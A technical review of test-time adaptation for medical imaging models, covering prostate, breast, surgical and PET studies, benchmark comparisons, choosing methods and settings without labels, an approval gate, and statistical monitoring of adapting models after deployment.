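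Their own detector takes extra guidance from a large pretrained vision model and gives more weight to rare classes. At 0.3 false alarms per image, its recall was 0.45 on one new collection and 0.43 on another, compared with 0.05 and 0.31 for an earlier teacher–student method. It still missed more than half of the lesions, and it adapted to each collection in advance, which is easier than adapting as patients arrive.

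### Learning anatomy to find cancer

Training on a side task avoids labelling missed cancers as normal, because the side task's labels are not about cancer. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* traces the idea to a method called Test-Time Training. That method uses a network with a shared encoder, which extracts features, and two outputs. One output does the main task, and the other does a task that needs no expert, such as predicting how far software has rotated the image. At the new site, the method adjusts the encoder using only the side task's loss, in the hope that this will also improve the main task.

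*Learning Prostate Anatomy at Test Time for Cancer Detection in Micro-Ultrasound* (Dzikunu, Abootorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses outlining the prostate as the side task. Doctors use micro-ultrasound, a high-frequency form of ultrasound that shows fine detail, to guide biopsies. The model estimates whether the tissue along the needle's path contains cancer. Its training images came from 693 patients scanned at five institutions between 2013 and 2016. The 118 test patients were scanned between 2021 and 2024 on a newer version of the scanner, 76 at centre B and 42 at centre C.

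For each image, a separate fixed network outlines the prostate. A small output added to the cancer model predicts the same outline from the model's features, and the software adjusts that output and the encoder's first layers for ten steps to improve the match. The later layers, which stay unchanged, then process the adapted features to detect any cancer. The software restores the encoder before the next image.

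The table shows the AUC. Significant cancer here means grade group 3 or higher, and a core is the tissue from one needle.

| Method | Significant, per patient (B / C) | Significant, per core (B / C) | Any cancer, per core (B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.776 / 0.794 | 0.785 / 0.845 | 0.715 / 0.738 |
| Tent | 0.760 / 0.750 | 0.801 / 0.819 | 0.745 / 0.686 |
| SAR | 0.795 / 0.792 | 0.809 / 0.825 | 0.733 / 0.705 |
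| Prostate outlining | 0.798 / 0.843 | 0.810 / 0.878 | 0.730 / 0.723 |

Averaged over the two centres, the side task raised the AUC for significant cancer by 3.6 percentage points at the patient level and 2.9 at the core level. For any cancer, the mean AUC did not change, because the AUC rose at B and fell by the same amount at C. The confidence intervals are wide, especially at C, where the interval for the patient-level AUC runs from 0.668 to 0.899 without adaptation and from 0.734 to 0.928 with it.

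The result also depends on details that a new hospital could not tune without labels. The per-patient AUC averaged 0.785 with no adaptation, 0.760 after two steps, 0.821 after ten and 0.782 after twenty. Adapting all the encoder's layers lowered it to 0.749, and using image reconstruction as the task instead of the outline gave 0.765. Since these comparisons used the test centres, the gain at ten steps may be somewhat overestimated.

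Dzikunu and colleagues attribute the gain to the prostate remaining recognisable on any scanner, which gives the encoder a stable target. This is plausible but indirect. The added output starts from random weights and never trains on images from the old scanner, so nothing in the loss pulls the features back towards their old values. The labels were also far from perfect, with the fixed network's Dice ranging from 0.36 to 0.99 in 32 cases with expert outlines. Adaptation improved the AUC for significant cancer in 12 of the 14 patients for whom it could be computed, including all three with the poorest outlines, but it improved the AUC for any cancer in only 13 of 32.

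### Starting afresh with each patient

Restoring the source model after each patient limits a bad update to that patient. It also suits hospitals with several scanners. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* points out that even if a hospital waited to collect a batch, the images might not be alike.

That method outlines breast tumours on MRI. The source model first processes the scan from three directions. The software then combines the outlines and keeps only confident pixels, which need a probability of about 0.92 in the direction with the sharpest images and about 0.97 in the other two. The model then trains for one pass over small blocks of the same scan, with losses that also penalize disagreement between directions.

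On one outside dataset, with 30 test patients, the mean Dice rose from 0.625 to 0.681. Training on labelled scans from both the old and the new dataset gave 0.701. On another outside dataset, the mean Dice stayed at 0.659. Batch normalisation seems to have prevented a gain there, because the Dice rose by about four points when the network used instance normalisation, which rescales each feature within each image. When the method replaced the stored batch statistics with the patient's own, the Dice on the first dataset fell to 0.381.

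Surgical video lends itself to adapting the model one recording at a time. In *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) carry changes to the model from frame to frame and restore the source model when a new video begins. Their software shifts the previous frame's outline to follow movement and uses the high-confidence parts as labels for the current frame. It updates the model only when the prediction is uncertain. They tested it on video frames with simulated blood, blur, smoke and poor light, each at three levels.

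Under the worst lighting, adaptation raised Dice from 0.369 to 0.872, but the fixed model did better in nine of the twelve conditions, usually by one to three points. On five videos that were not used to choose the source model, the fixed model did better in ten of the twelve. Uncertainty was a poor predictor of when an update would help. Smoke triggered many updates, yet the adapted model did worse than the fixed one at every smoke level.

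The self-made labels contributed very little. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics, with no labels or gradient steps, already reached a Dice of 0.871 in the worst light. When Jiang and colleagues updated the model on the same frames with and without the labels from earlier frames, the mean Dice was 0.887 both times. The full method took 71 milliseconds per frame, compared with 10 for the fixed model.

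### Carrying changes forward

Cao and colleagues tested how long the benefit of adaptation lasts when a model keeps its changes. They ran a detector trained on clear street scenes through 500 images each of fog, motion blur, snow, excess brightness and defocus, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds in total. The table shows mAP@50 (%) in fog and the mean over all conditions and rounds. MemCLR is a teacher–student method with a memory of features from earlier images, and CoTTA resets a few random weights to their source values after each step.

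| Method | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 5 | Fog, round 10 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 16.4 |
| Tent | 35.8 | 30.7 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| MemCLR | 37.7 | 45.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| CoTTA | 38.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 19.1 |
| Cao and colleagues | 39.2 | 49.4 | 46.2 | 29.2 |

Over repeated rounds on the same 500 foggy images, MemCLR gained more than seven points by round 5 but had lost them all by round 10. In snow, its score was still rising, from 5.1% to 7.5%. The decline in fog could come from accumulated errors, where wrong labels produce a worse teacher, which then produces more wrong labels. It could also come from forgetting, where training on one condition overwrites weights that another condition needs. Reusing the same images probably inflates the early gains, since a hospital does not see the same patients ten times.

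The detector also drew different boxes on the same foggy scene depending on which images it had processed before. In a hospital, the same radiograph could get one result on Monday and another on Friday after a week of intensive-care patients. Alternating between two scanners causes a similar problem, because changes to the model that suit one scanner may not suit the other.

Restoring some of the model's weights to their source values limits how far it can drift. CoTTA picks the weights to reset at random, which can erase something useful the model has just learned. Another approach resets the weights that affect the current predictions least. Cao and colleagues combine the two, so any weight can be reset, but less influential weights are more likely to be. Their system reached 28.6% with no restoration, 28.7% with random restoration, 28.3% with influence-based restoration and 29.2% with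 the combination. The differences are small, and influence-based restoration did slightly worse than no restoration.

Skipping updates gave a similarly small improvement but saved time. The system pauses updates when the mean score of its boxes differs from its running average by more than about 30%. This removed a fifth of the updates and raised the mean from 29.0% to 29.2%.

A memory of past cases can also limit how far the model drifts. Wang, Chen and colleagues store feature means and standard deviations from up to 500 training images before delivery. For each new image, the software finds the two closest entries and trains the student to match their average. This works on images without any defect, where the boxes provide little training signal. In the hardest setting, where the unadapted detector lost 25.7 points, the drop was 24.4 with boxes alone, 18.9 with the memory alone and 8.5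 with both. The memory never changes, so errors at the new site cannot corrupt it. However, it only represents patients from the training data, so a disease absent from them has no close match.

Dzikunu and colleagues mention ReservoirTTA, a method for handling imaging conditions that recur. It keeps several adapted versions of a model and sorts incoming images by style. A hospital that knows which scanner took each image could keep one version per scanner and skip the sorting.

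### When other people's images affect a patient's result

A fixed model that processes each patient separately gives the same answer for a scan whatever else the hospital scanned that day. With adaptation, the answer can depend on other patients in two ways. If the model uses batch statistics, other scans in the batch can change the answer, as in the earlier example of the faint tumour. If the model keeps its changes after each patient, earlier patients can also affect the answer.

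Earlier patients can still influence the model after its weights are restored. The prostate method restores its encoder after each image but keeps the added output that draws the outline, along with the state of the optimiser, which depends on past gradients. Both affect how the encoder changes for the next patient. For the first patients at a new site, the encoder adapts using an almost untrained output, while later patients benefit from the output's training on everyone before them.

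Harm can happen by accident, for example when a technician runs test images of a plastic phantom or a routing error sends knee radiographs to a chest model. A fixed model would return nonsense for those images but would not change. An adapting model may train on them, and the altered model would then be used on the next real patient.

Someone could also do this deliberately. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed with everyday photographs that manipulating a small share of the images in a batch can cause errors on other users' untouched images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) re-examined the risk in a more realistic setting, where honest and hostile users send images to the same continually updated model. That setting would be closer to a cloud service that adapts one model for many hospitals than to a model that receives images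 only from a hospital's own scanners.

*MedBN* (2024) reports that defences against manipulated training data mostly do not apply to test-time adaptation, and that earlier defences designed for test-time adaptation had limited effect in its experiments. It proposes computing normalisation statistics with the median instead of the mean, a change developers can add to most adaptation methods. (The "Med" in the name refers to the median, not medicine.) A few extreme values can move a mean a long way but hardly shift a median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 and the median is 3.

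The median protects only the statistics, so the model could still train on a false label from a manipulated image. Processing each patient alone and then restoring everything, including any memory and the optimiser, prevents one patient's images from having any effect on another's predictions.

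## How often adaptation helps, and choosing a method with few or no labels

Tent helped a fetal ultrasound detector in one direction of transfer and harmed it in the other, so a hospital can learn little about its own case from a few published transfers. Studies that compare many methods under the same conditions give a better idea of how often adaptation helps. They also show that without labels it is hard to pick a helpful method, or even a safe setting for one.

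### Twenty methods on seven pairs of datasets

For the MedSeg-TTA benchmark (December 2025), Yu and colleagues tested 20 adaptation methods on seven types of medical image. For each type, they trained a standard U-Net on one dataset and adapted it to another, for example from chest radiographs taken in Shenzhen to ones from Montgomery County in the US. They sorted the methods into four families of five. Image methods change the image, feature methods align the network's internal features, output methods train on confidence or pseudo-labels, and prior-based methods use expected shapes or learned prompts.

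The table shows the mean Dice for each family, and how many of the 20 methods did better than the unadapted model.

| Images | Unadapted | Image | Feature | Output | Prior | Methods that improved Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 0.595 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 18 |
| Liver CT | 0.660 | 0.716 | 0.687 | 0.724 | 0.697 | 20 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 16 |
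| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.481 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.578 | 19 |
| Bowel tissue slides | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.798 | 6 |
| Skin lesion photographs | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.853 | 9 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 18 |

Of the 140 combinations, 106 improved Dice. The largest average gains came on ultrasound, CT and brain MRI, the three image types on which the unadapted model was weakest. On tissue slides, 14 of the 20 methods made results worse.

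The paper's text often doesn't match its tables. Yu and colleagues write that all four families beat the unadapted model across image types. This holds for the average over all seven types, but three families did worse than the unadapted model on tissue slides and two did worse on skin lesions (the prior methods by only 0.0006). They report that 15 methods improved results on retinal images and 17 on chest radiographs, while the tables show 16 and 18. They also write that half the methods improved the outline of the whole brain tumour, but only six did. The gains on brain MRI came from the tumour's core and the part that takes up contrast agent.

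The paper wrongly labels the retinal images as OCT, although they are colour photographs of the back of the eye. It also wrongly describes a fall in HD95 from 62.78 to 10.67 for ultrasound as a worsening, although it is a large improvement.

One method, SFDA-FSM, accounts for much of the image family's lead. It raised Dice on ultrasound from 0.481 to 0.833, while the family's other four methods averaged 0.511. Without it, the family's mean on tissue slides would be 0.796, and all four families would score below the unadapted model there. The ultrasound result is well above the 0.722 that the U-Net achieved on held-out images from its own training dataset. The new dataset's images may be easier to outline once they resemble the training images, but a result this large needs to be replicated by another group.

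The output family's averages seem to exclude SmaRT, one of its five methods, for at least five of the seven image types. Including SmaRT would raise the family's mean on CT from 0.724 to 0.747, make it equal to that of the prior methods on ultrasound, and lower it to 0.788 on tissue slides. With five methods per family, including or omitting one can change which family looks best.

Each type of image also has only one pair of datasets. The tissue slides could have been a hard case because of their staining, their source model or something particular to those two datasets, and another pair might rank the methods differently. Yu and colleagues also discarded tissue patches with less than 1% tumour. A hospital could not do this without labels, and discarding these patches removes the ones where false alarms would be easiest to see.

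Several of the 20 methods were not designed for test-time adaptation in the strict sense. Some adapt to a whole collection of images before making the first prediction. DANN was originally designed to compare images from the old and new sites during training, and SaTTCA relies on a user's clicks. The 106 successes therefore do not mean that a hospital's chosen method has a 76% chance of helping.

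### Patients who do worse when the average does not change

An average gain or loss across a dataset can hide opposite effects on individual patients. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of EATA to adapt a heart MRI model to each of 230 cases from another manufacturer's scanners, restoring the source model after each case. The mean Dice changed by only 0.00006, but 58.7% of cases got worse. The confidence interval implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so most of these losses were probably too small to matter clinically.

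The researchers then tried to decide case by case whether to keep the adaptation. After one adaptation step, their software compares the outlines from before and after. If the two disagree over a large area or in many separate places, it goes back to the source model. On the heart scans it did so in 130 of 230 cases, and the share of cases that got worse fell to 20.0%. But the mean Dice was 0.849, the same as without adaptation, so leaving the model alone would have been as accurate on average and made no case worse.

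On 93 prostate scans, two steps of adaptation raised Dice from 0.738 to 0.753. The case-by-case rule avoided harm but raised Dice only to 0.739. The rule also needed labelled scans to set its thresholds, and Wang and colleagues made four of their design choices while they could see the test data. None of the measures they tried could predict which patients' Dice scores would fall, with AUCs between 0.37 and 0.56.

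### Why settings are hard to choose without labels

After choosing a method, a hospital still has to set its step size, the number of steps and which weights it may change. Dzikunu and colleagues found a gain for prostate cancer after ten steps, but it had disappeared by twenty. Wang and colleagues looked for the number of steps that caused the smallest share of harmful changes to the outlines. On the heart scans, the best number was two on the labelled tuning set and three on the test set. On the prostate scans, it was one on the tuning set and three on the test set.

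Without labels, the model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to choosing a method, because a collapsed model is also confident. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on everyday photographs in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. On distorted images from 100 classes, the unadapted model had an accuracy of 53.6%. Tent reached 60.2% with its best setting, but only 5.3% with the setting that gave the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions. Choosing settings by accuracy on the old data, agreement between altered copies of an image, or how tightly the features clustered did not work consistently either.

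The rule for choosing settings also changed how the methods ranked. When Cygert and colleagues chose settings with the test labels, EATA ranked second of the seven methods and Tent ranked sixth. Under four of the five label-free rules, Tent did better than EATA. Methods with more settings have more to gain from test labels because they have more combinations to search.

Settings that suit a short test can fail in longer use. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the distorted images ten times, the Tent settings they had chosen on another dataset gave 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best settings. MEMO, the only method robust to the choice of settings, restores the source model after every image.

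Choosing between finished models is difficult for the same reason. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 versions of models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia and glaucoma, and tried 13 label-free rules for picking one. Their methods train on labelled images from the old site together with unlabelled new ones, which is not test-time adaptation, but the hospital still has to choose a model without labels.

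Averaged over 11 transfers, balanced accuracy was 84.5% for the best model in each pool and 78.2% for the model picked by the best label-free rule. The best rule differed from transfer to transfer and could only be found with labels, so a hospital without labels would do worse. In one transfer, the same rule ranked the versions of one algorithm almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88) and those of another partly in reverse (−0.42). Many rules picked adapted models that did worse than no adaptation. Averaging the predictions of all the selected models gave 78.0% without knowing the best rule, but it requires running many models on every image.

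### How test labels inflate published gains

If researchers try many settings and report the best test result, part of the gain is luck. Suppose ten settings have no real effect on Dice, and the measured mean change for each has an independent standard error of 0.01. On average, the best of the ten will appear to improve Dice by about 0.015. Settings of one method tend to make similar errors, which makes this bias smaller, but small medical test sets make it larger.

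Even if the remaining gain is real, a hospital without labels may be unable to find the setting that produces it. Tent reached 60.2%, for example, but a hospital that chose its setting by entropy would have got 5.3%.

The 84.5% accuracy that Xiong and colleagues reported is probably partly due to luck too. For each transfer, they picked the best of more than a thousand saved versions using the same images on which they measured its accuracy, and the brain MRI sets had only about 100 images. Choosing without labels therefore probably lowers accuracy by less than the 6.3-point gap suggests.

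MedSeg-TTA does not report how the settings for its 20 methods were chosen. It acknowledges that results depend heavily on step size and on which layers are updated, and that a systematic search for the best settings is not feasible without labelled validation images.

### A gate that can decline to adapt

When method selection is unreliable, one option is to require evidence before replacing the source model. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedAdaptAgent*, describe a system in which a language model plans adaptation experiments and a separate gate controls whether the result is used. They tested it with U-Nets on ten segmentation transfers, some between hospitals or scanners and others between scan types, such as CT to MRI.

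Without labels, applying the same method to every transfer did more harm than good. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics and Tent each harmed six of the ten transfers, and SAR and EATA each harmed seven. Mean Dice fell from 0.483 without adaptation to 0.439 with re-estimated statistics, 0.457 with Tent, 0.278 with SAR and 0.277 with EATA. SAR, which had hardly changed the models in the earlier studies, scored 0 on three transfers where the unadapted model had scored between 0.383 and 0.744.

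The gate compares each adapted model with the source model. It first computes a plausibility score q, which is higher when predictions are confident, when the outlined area is close to the expected size and when the outline has few separate pieces. Then GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, looks at both outlines on up to six images and picks the better one. If p is the share of images on which it prefers the adapted model, the final score is

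$$z=\Delta q+0.20\,(p-0.5)-0.02\,|\ln\rho_r|-0.01\,|\ln\rho_n|$$

where Δq is the change in q, and ρᵣ and ρₙ are the ratios of the new area and number of pieces to the old ones. Each logarithm counts as at most 2. The gate accepts a model only if q has not fallen, z is at least 0.03, and the outlines are neither empty, badly fragmented nor far from the expected size.

One visual judgement can decide whether the gate accepts the adapted model. Suppose q rises by 0.02, the area grows by 20% and the number of pieces stays the same. If GPT-5.2 chooses the adapted outline on four of six images, z is 0.050 and the gate accepts the model. If it chooses the adapted outline on only three, z is 0.016 and the hospital keeps the source model.

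| Rule without labels | Models replaced | Replacements that did harm | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the source model | 0 | – | 0.483 |
| Lowest entropy | 9 | 5 | 0.460 |
| Plausibility score q alone | 8 | 4 | 0.460 |
| Visual comparison alone | 3 | 1 | 0.496 |
| Full gate | 2 | 0 | 0.502 |

The gate accepted two updates, both on retinal photographs, and declined the other eight. Both accepted updates were harmless, but this is little evidence of safety, because a gate whose accepted updates were harmful half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of accepting two harmless ones. Gu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and say that these thresholds do not bound the risk of harm. A simpler gate for classifiers, which had no visual comparison, accepted harmful updates in 4 of 13 transfers.

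Caution also meant that better models went unused. On liver MRI, new normalisation statistics would have raised the Dice of a CT-trained model from 0.089 to 0.385, but the gate kept the source model. On one of the two transfers where it accepted an update, it selected a model that scored 0.520 over one that scored 0.707.

### What a few labels add

Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between improving method selection without labels and using a small number of labelled images. For each transfer, the hindsight row below shows the best test score among the source model and the four methods that use no labels.

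| Labelled images | Approach | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source model | 0.483 |
| 0 | Gate | 0.502 |
| 0 | Best choice in hindsight | 0.558 |
| 1 | Label used only to choose a model | 0.516 |
| 20 | Labels used only to choose a model | 0.527 |
| 5 | Labels used to train and choose | 0.694 |
| 20 | Labels used to train and choose | 0.774 |

Even a perfect rule for choosing among these methods that use no labels would have improved results less than training on five labelled images. Fine-tuning part of the network on five images harmed one of the ten transfers and reached a mean of 0.737, better than the full system's 0.694. The same procedure with only one labelled image harmed seven of the ten.

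Most of the gain came from drastic changes, such as using a CT-trained model on MRI. Four transfers were closer to an ordinary move between hospitals: prostate MRI from another hospital, retinal photographs from another centre, heart MRI from another manufacturer's scanner, and heart MRI at another field strength. Their mean Dice rose only from 0.788 to 0.818 with 20 labels, and the system kept the source model in two of the four.

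The design also favours the labelled results. Gu and colleagues assigned images individually, so slices from one patient could be in both the adaptation and test sets. Neighbouring slices look very similar, so a model trained on one tends to do well on the next. Gu and colleagues also used expert outlines to find slices that contained the structure, and did not count this work in the 20 labels. Each result comes from a single run.

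In a separate experiment with 3D scans, a CT-trained model that outlines the spleen scored 0 on MRI. After adaptation with 20 labelled scans, 13 for training and 7 for choosing a model, it scored 0.230 on ten scans not used for adaptation. The task differs from those in the table, but the result shows that 20 labelled scans do not guarantee a usable model.

When labels are available, the gate estimates how uncertain the measured gain is by drawing 2,000 random resamples of the labelled cases. In its stricter mode, it accepts the new model only if the gain is positive in at least 90% of them. Most updates must also gain at least 0.005 on average. For classifiers with 12 to 18 labels, these rules led to 9 harmful replacements in 52 decisions, compared with 13 when the system chose the model with the highest score. In one case, a model scored higher than the source model on 12 labelled radiographs,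 but its AUC on the test set was 0.617, compared with 0.788 for the source model.

More labels help most when some of the options perform very badly. With 100 labelled photographs, Cygert and colleagues usually found settings within one percentage point of the best. At 60% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points, so it cannot reliably separate 59% from 60%, but it is easily large enough to detect a model whose accuracy has collapsed to 5%. Xiong and colleagues reached 79.5% with labels for 5% of the new images, or 25 scans for brain MRI. This was 1.3 points better than the best label-free rule, but the labelled images seem to have been part of the test set, so the real advantage may be smaller.

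A random sample contains too few positive cases of a rare finding. Oedema has a prevalence of 2% in the NIH radiographs, so 100 labelled images would include about two patients with it. A hospital would need about 2,500 images to find 50 such patients, and even then a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The hospital could save labelling time by searching old reports for positive cases, but it would have to correct for prevalence when estimating how many flagged patients are ill.

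### What a fair test would look like

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes choosing all settings on one held-out dataset and testing them on others, and comparing new methods with well-tuned simple ones. Cygert and colleagues add that researchers should state how they chose their settings and should test long streams and streams sorted by class. Wu, Tang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation*, stress separating patients and testing on outside devices. For a method meant for hospitals, these proposals lead to a procedure like this:

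1. Keep all images of a patient in the same set, and test on hospitals that played no part in designing the method.
2. Choose the method, its settings and any rule for declining an update on other hospitals' data, then fix them. If the method needs local labels, count all of them, including those used to select images.
3. Present patients in the order they arrived, over weeks or months, with the batch sizes the hospital would use.
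4. Compare the method with the source model, with new normalisation statistics alone and, if it uses labels, with a new threshold or fine-tuning on the same labels.
5. Report every transfer and the share of patients who did worse, along with the average.

Choosing settings at other hospitals measures what a hospital without labels could expect, including cases where the settings fail to transfer, as the ten-fold repeat of the photographs showed they can.

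### Lesion detectors and prospective use

Neither MedSeg-TTA nor the studies by Gu, Xiong and Wang and their colleagues tested a detector. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors under changed conditions, describes test-time adaptation as "barely explored in detection". Selection is also harder for detectors, because a hospital has to choose score and overlap thresholds as well as the adaptation settings. Lower entropy could mean that the detector gives the lesions it reports more confident scores, or that it has stopped reporting the doubtful ones.

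*Unsupervised Adaptation from FDG to PSMA PET/CT for 3D Lesion Detection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of lesion detectors. PET/CT combines a map of a radioactive tracer with a CT scan. The researchers adapted a detector from FDG, a tracer for many cancers, to PSMA, a tracer for prostate cancer. They trained it on pseudo-labels from 258 unlabelled PSMA scans, together with the original labelled FDG scans, so this method is not test-time adaptation. A change of tracer is also a bigger shift than a change of hospital.

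On 74 test scans, average precision at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.1 rose from 0.225 to 0.582 with ordinary pseudo-labels. Adjusting for the different sizes and numbers of lesions raised it by another 0.031, to 0.613. Fine-tuning on labelled PSMA scans gave 0.729, which was 0.116 higher still, but it took a whole labelled training set rather than a handful of scans. The study set aside 37 PSMA scans for validation, so labels may have influenced the settings of the unlabelled methods.

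All these medical comparisons used existing datasets, and none followed patients as they arrived at a hospital. The comparisons cannot show whether radiologists using an adapted detector would find more lesions, or how many more healthy people those radiologists would recall. Gu and colleagues ask for independent validation on local patients before clinical use, and Wu and colleagues call for prospective studies of the effect on care.

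## Monitoring an adapting model and approving its changes

A test on local patients evaluates the model only as it was at the time of the test. If the model keeps learning, its weights soon change, and the hospital needs a way to notice if its performance gets worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They describe current practice as occasional manual checks of average performance, which can hide a decline in one group of patients.

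The labels needed to check a model's predictions arrive late, if at all. Suppose a biopsy result takes two weeks, and a hospital takes 200 radiographs a day and updates its model after each one. The model will have changed 2,800 times when the result arrives. The biopsy shows whether an old version was right about that patient, but the hospital has to run the current version on the stored image to find out whether it is right too.

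### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Methods such as Tent train a model to be more confident, so its confidence tends to rise whether it is improving or collapsing. Confidence can be checked immediately, but a rise is therefore weak evidence of improvement. In the earlier example of four samples, mean confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.85 over the three steps in which the model stops detecting the only tumour.

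Treating very high confidence as a warning works only in extreme cases. SAR returns to the source model when the average entropy of its predictions falls too low, but a week of healthy screening patients with easy images can also lower entropy.

### A test that can run for months

Repeating an ordinary statistical test causes too many false alarms. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on new patients, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts.

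Their test follows the running error, which is the average error since monitoring began, with each version of the model counted on the images it processed. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_0+\epsilon$$

Here $L_t$ is a lower bound on the running error after t batches, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the source model's error on old images, and ε is the rise in error the hospital will tolerate. Schirmer and colleagues set ε to 5 percentage points and capped the total chance of a false alarm at 20%.

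Without labels, nobody can count the errors on new images, so the method uses uncertainty as a stand-in. The uncertainty u is 1 minus the highest class probability. On labelled images from the old site, the software finds the threshold λ that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. After each update, it runs the new version on the same labelled images and chooses λ again, because adaptation changes the scale of the model's confidence. If an assumption discussed below holds, then

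$$\text{running error}\;\ge\;\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}P(u_k>\lambda_k)\;-\;P(u_0>\lambda_0\text{ and the prediction is right})$$

The last term comes from the labelled images and allows for predictions that are uncertain but right.

Suppose the source model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled images, and uncertain but right on 4%. At the new site, 30% of predictions are uncertain, so the estimated error is at least 26%. The paper's formula adds a sampling margin of about 6 points to the original 10% error, and the tolerance adds another 5, which puts the alarm threshold at 21%. The alarm sounds once enough images have arrived to bring the sampling margin on the 26% estimate below 5 points.

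Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 labelled images worked almost as well as 1,000. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which using 100 images instead of 1,000 would raise the margin on the old error from 6 points to 19.

### What the false-alarm guarantee depends on

The guarantee assumes that correct but uncertain predictions do not become much more common. Their share may rise from the old site to the new one by no more than the share of confident errors at the new site. A new scanner could break this assumption by lowering the model's confidence on images it still classifies correctly, which might cause a false alarm. Checking the assumption requires labelled images from the new site. In the experiments, it held for nearly all the adapting models, apart from slight early violations. It failed throughout for the unadapted model on the most heavily distorted photographs.

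Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, but they can also keep the alarm silent, because the monitor counts them as successes.

The overall error rate is also a poor measure for rare diseases. If 2% of patients have oedema and the model starts to miss all of them, its error rate for oedema rises by at most 2 points, which is within the tolerance of 5 points. A monitor would not raise an alarm even if it had a label for every patient. The hospital has to measure sensitivity separately, which requires labels to identify the patients who have the disease.

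### How long the alarm took

On photographs with the strongest artificial noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every adaptation method in the main comparison. That is fewer than 800 images, or about four days at 200 radiographs a day. The monitor also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by giving Tent a very large step size. It raised no alarm on undistorted photographs or on satellite images, where the error remained within the limit.

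A simpler monitor, which averaged the raw uncertainty as if it were the error, missed most of the failures. The full method's alarm also failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, because uncertainty was a poor proxy for error there. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class average worked better for those methods, so the choice of monitor depends on the adaptation method.

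In the test with the strongest noise, the problem was present from the first image. A fault that starts later takes longer to detect, because the running error also averages in the earlier images, when the model did better. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 3,000 images and then 30%. Its running error then takes another 1,000 images to rise by 5 percentage points, even with perfect labels and no sampling margin. Restarting the monitor every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

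### Betting that nothing has changed

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor the entropy of predictions and treat either a rise or a fall as evidence that something has changed. The developer stores the prediction entropies for unlabelled images from the old site. For each new image, the software computes u, the share of stored entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

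The software then bets imaginary money that u will be above or below 0.5. It starts with a wealth W of 1 and chooses each stake s, between −2 and 2, before it processes the image:

$$W_j=W_{j-1}\,\bigl[1+s_j\,(u_j-0.5)\bigr]$$

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy has more than a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. If the new entropies are higher than before, wealth grows. With a stake of 1 and a u of 0.7 for every image, it grows by 20% per image and passes 20 after 17 images. Real values of u vary, so detection takes longer.

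Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model. Their method, POEM, trains the model to restore the old distribution of entropies instead of making every prediction more confident. On heavily distorted photographs, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 64.14% for EATA. On ordinary photographs, it hardly changed the model.

As POEM restores the old entropies, the wealth grows more slowly. This slowdown may mean that the model has adjusted to the new images, or only that it has regained its old level of confidence. A hospital that uses entropy to adapt its model should therefore also monitor a measure other than entropy. Bar and colleagues concede that a prevalence shift could trigger unnecessary adaptation. For example, opening a screening clinic would bring in many healthy patients and change the entropies, although the model might work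 as well as before.

Betting monitors can also be slow to detect a late shift, because they lose money on small bets while nothing is happening. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the median delay of an earlier version grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. Their version divides the starting money among many bettors, each of which starts betting at a different time. When shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, it detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods. It monitors scores from a fixed model, so a hospital could apply it to an unadapted copy running alongside the adapting model.

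None of these three studies tested its monitor on medical images. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, also show that two settings can produce the same unlabelled evidence but have different best adaptation methods, so better statistics cannot always identify the right method. In their experiments, changing only how the images arrived could change which method worked best without changing summaries that ignored image order. A hospital should therefore record the order and grouping of its images as well as daily averages.

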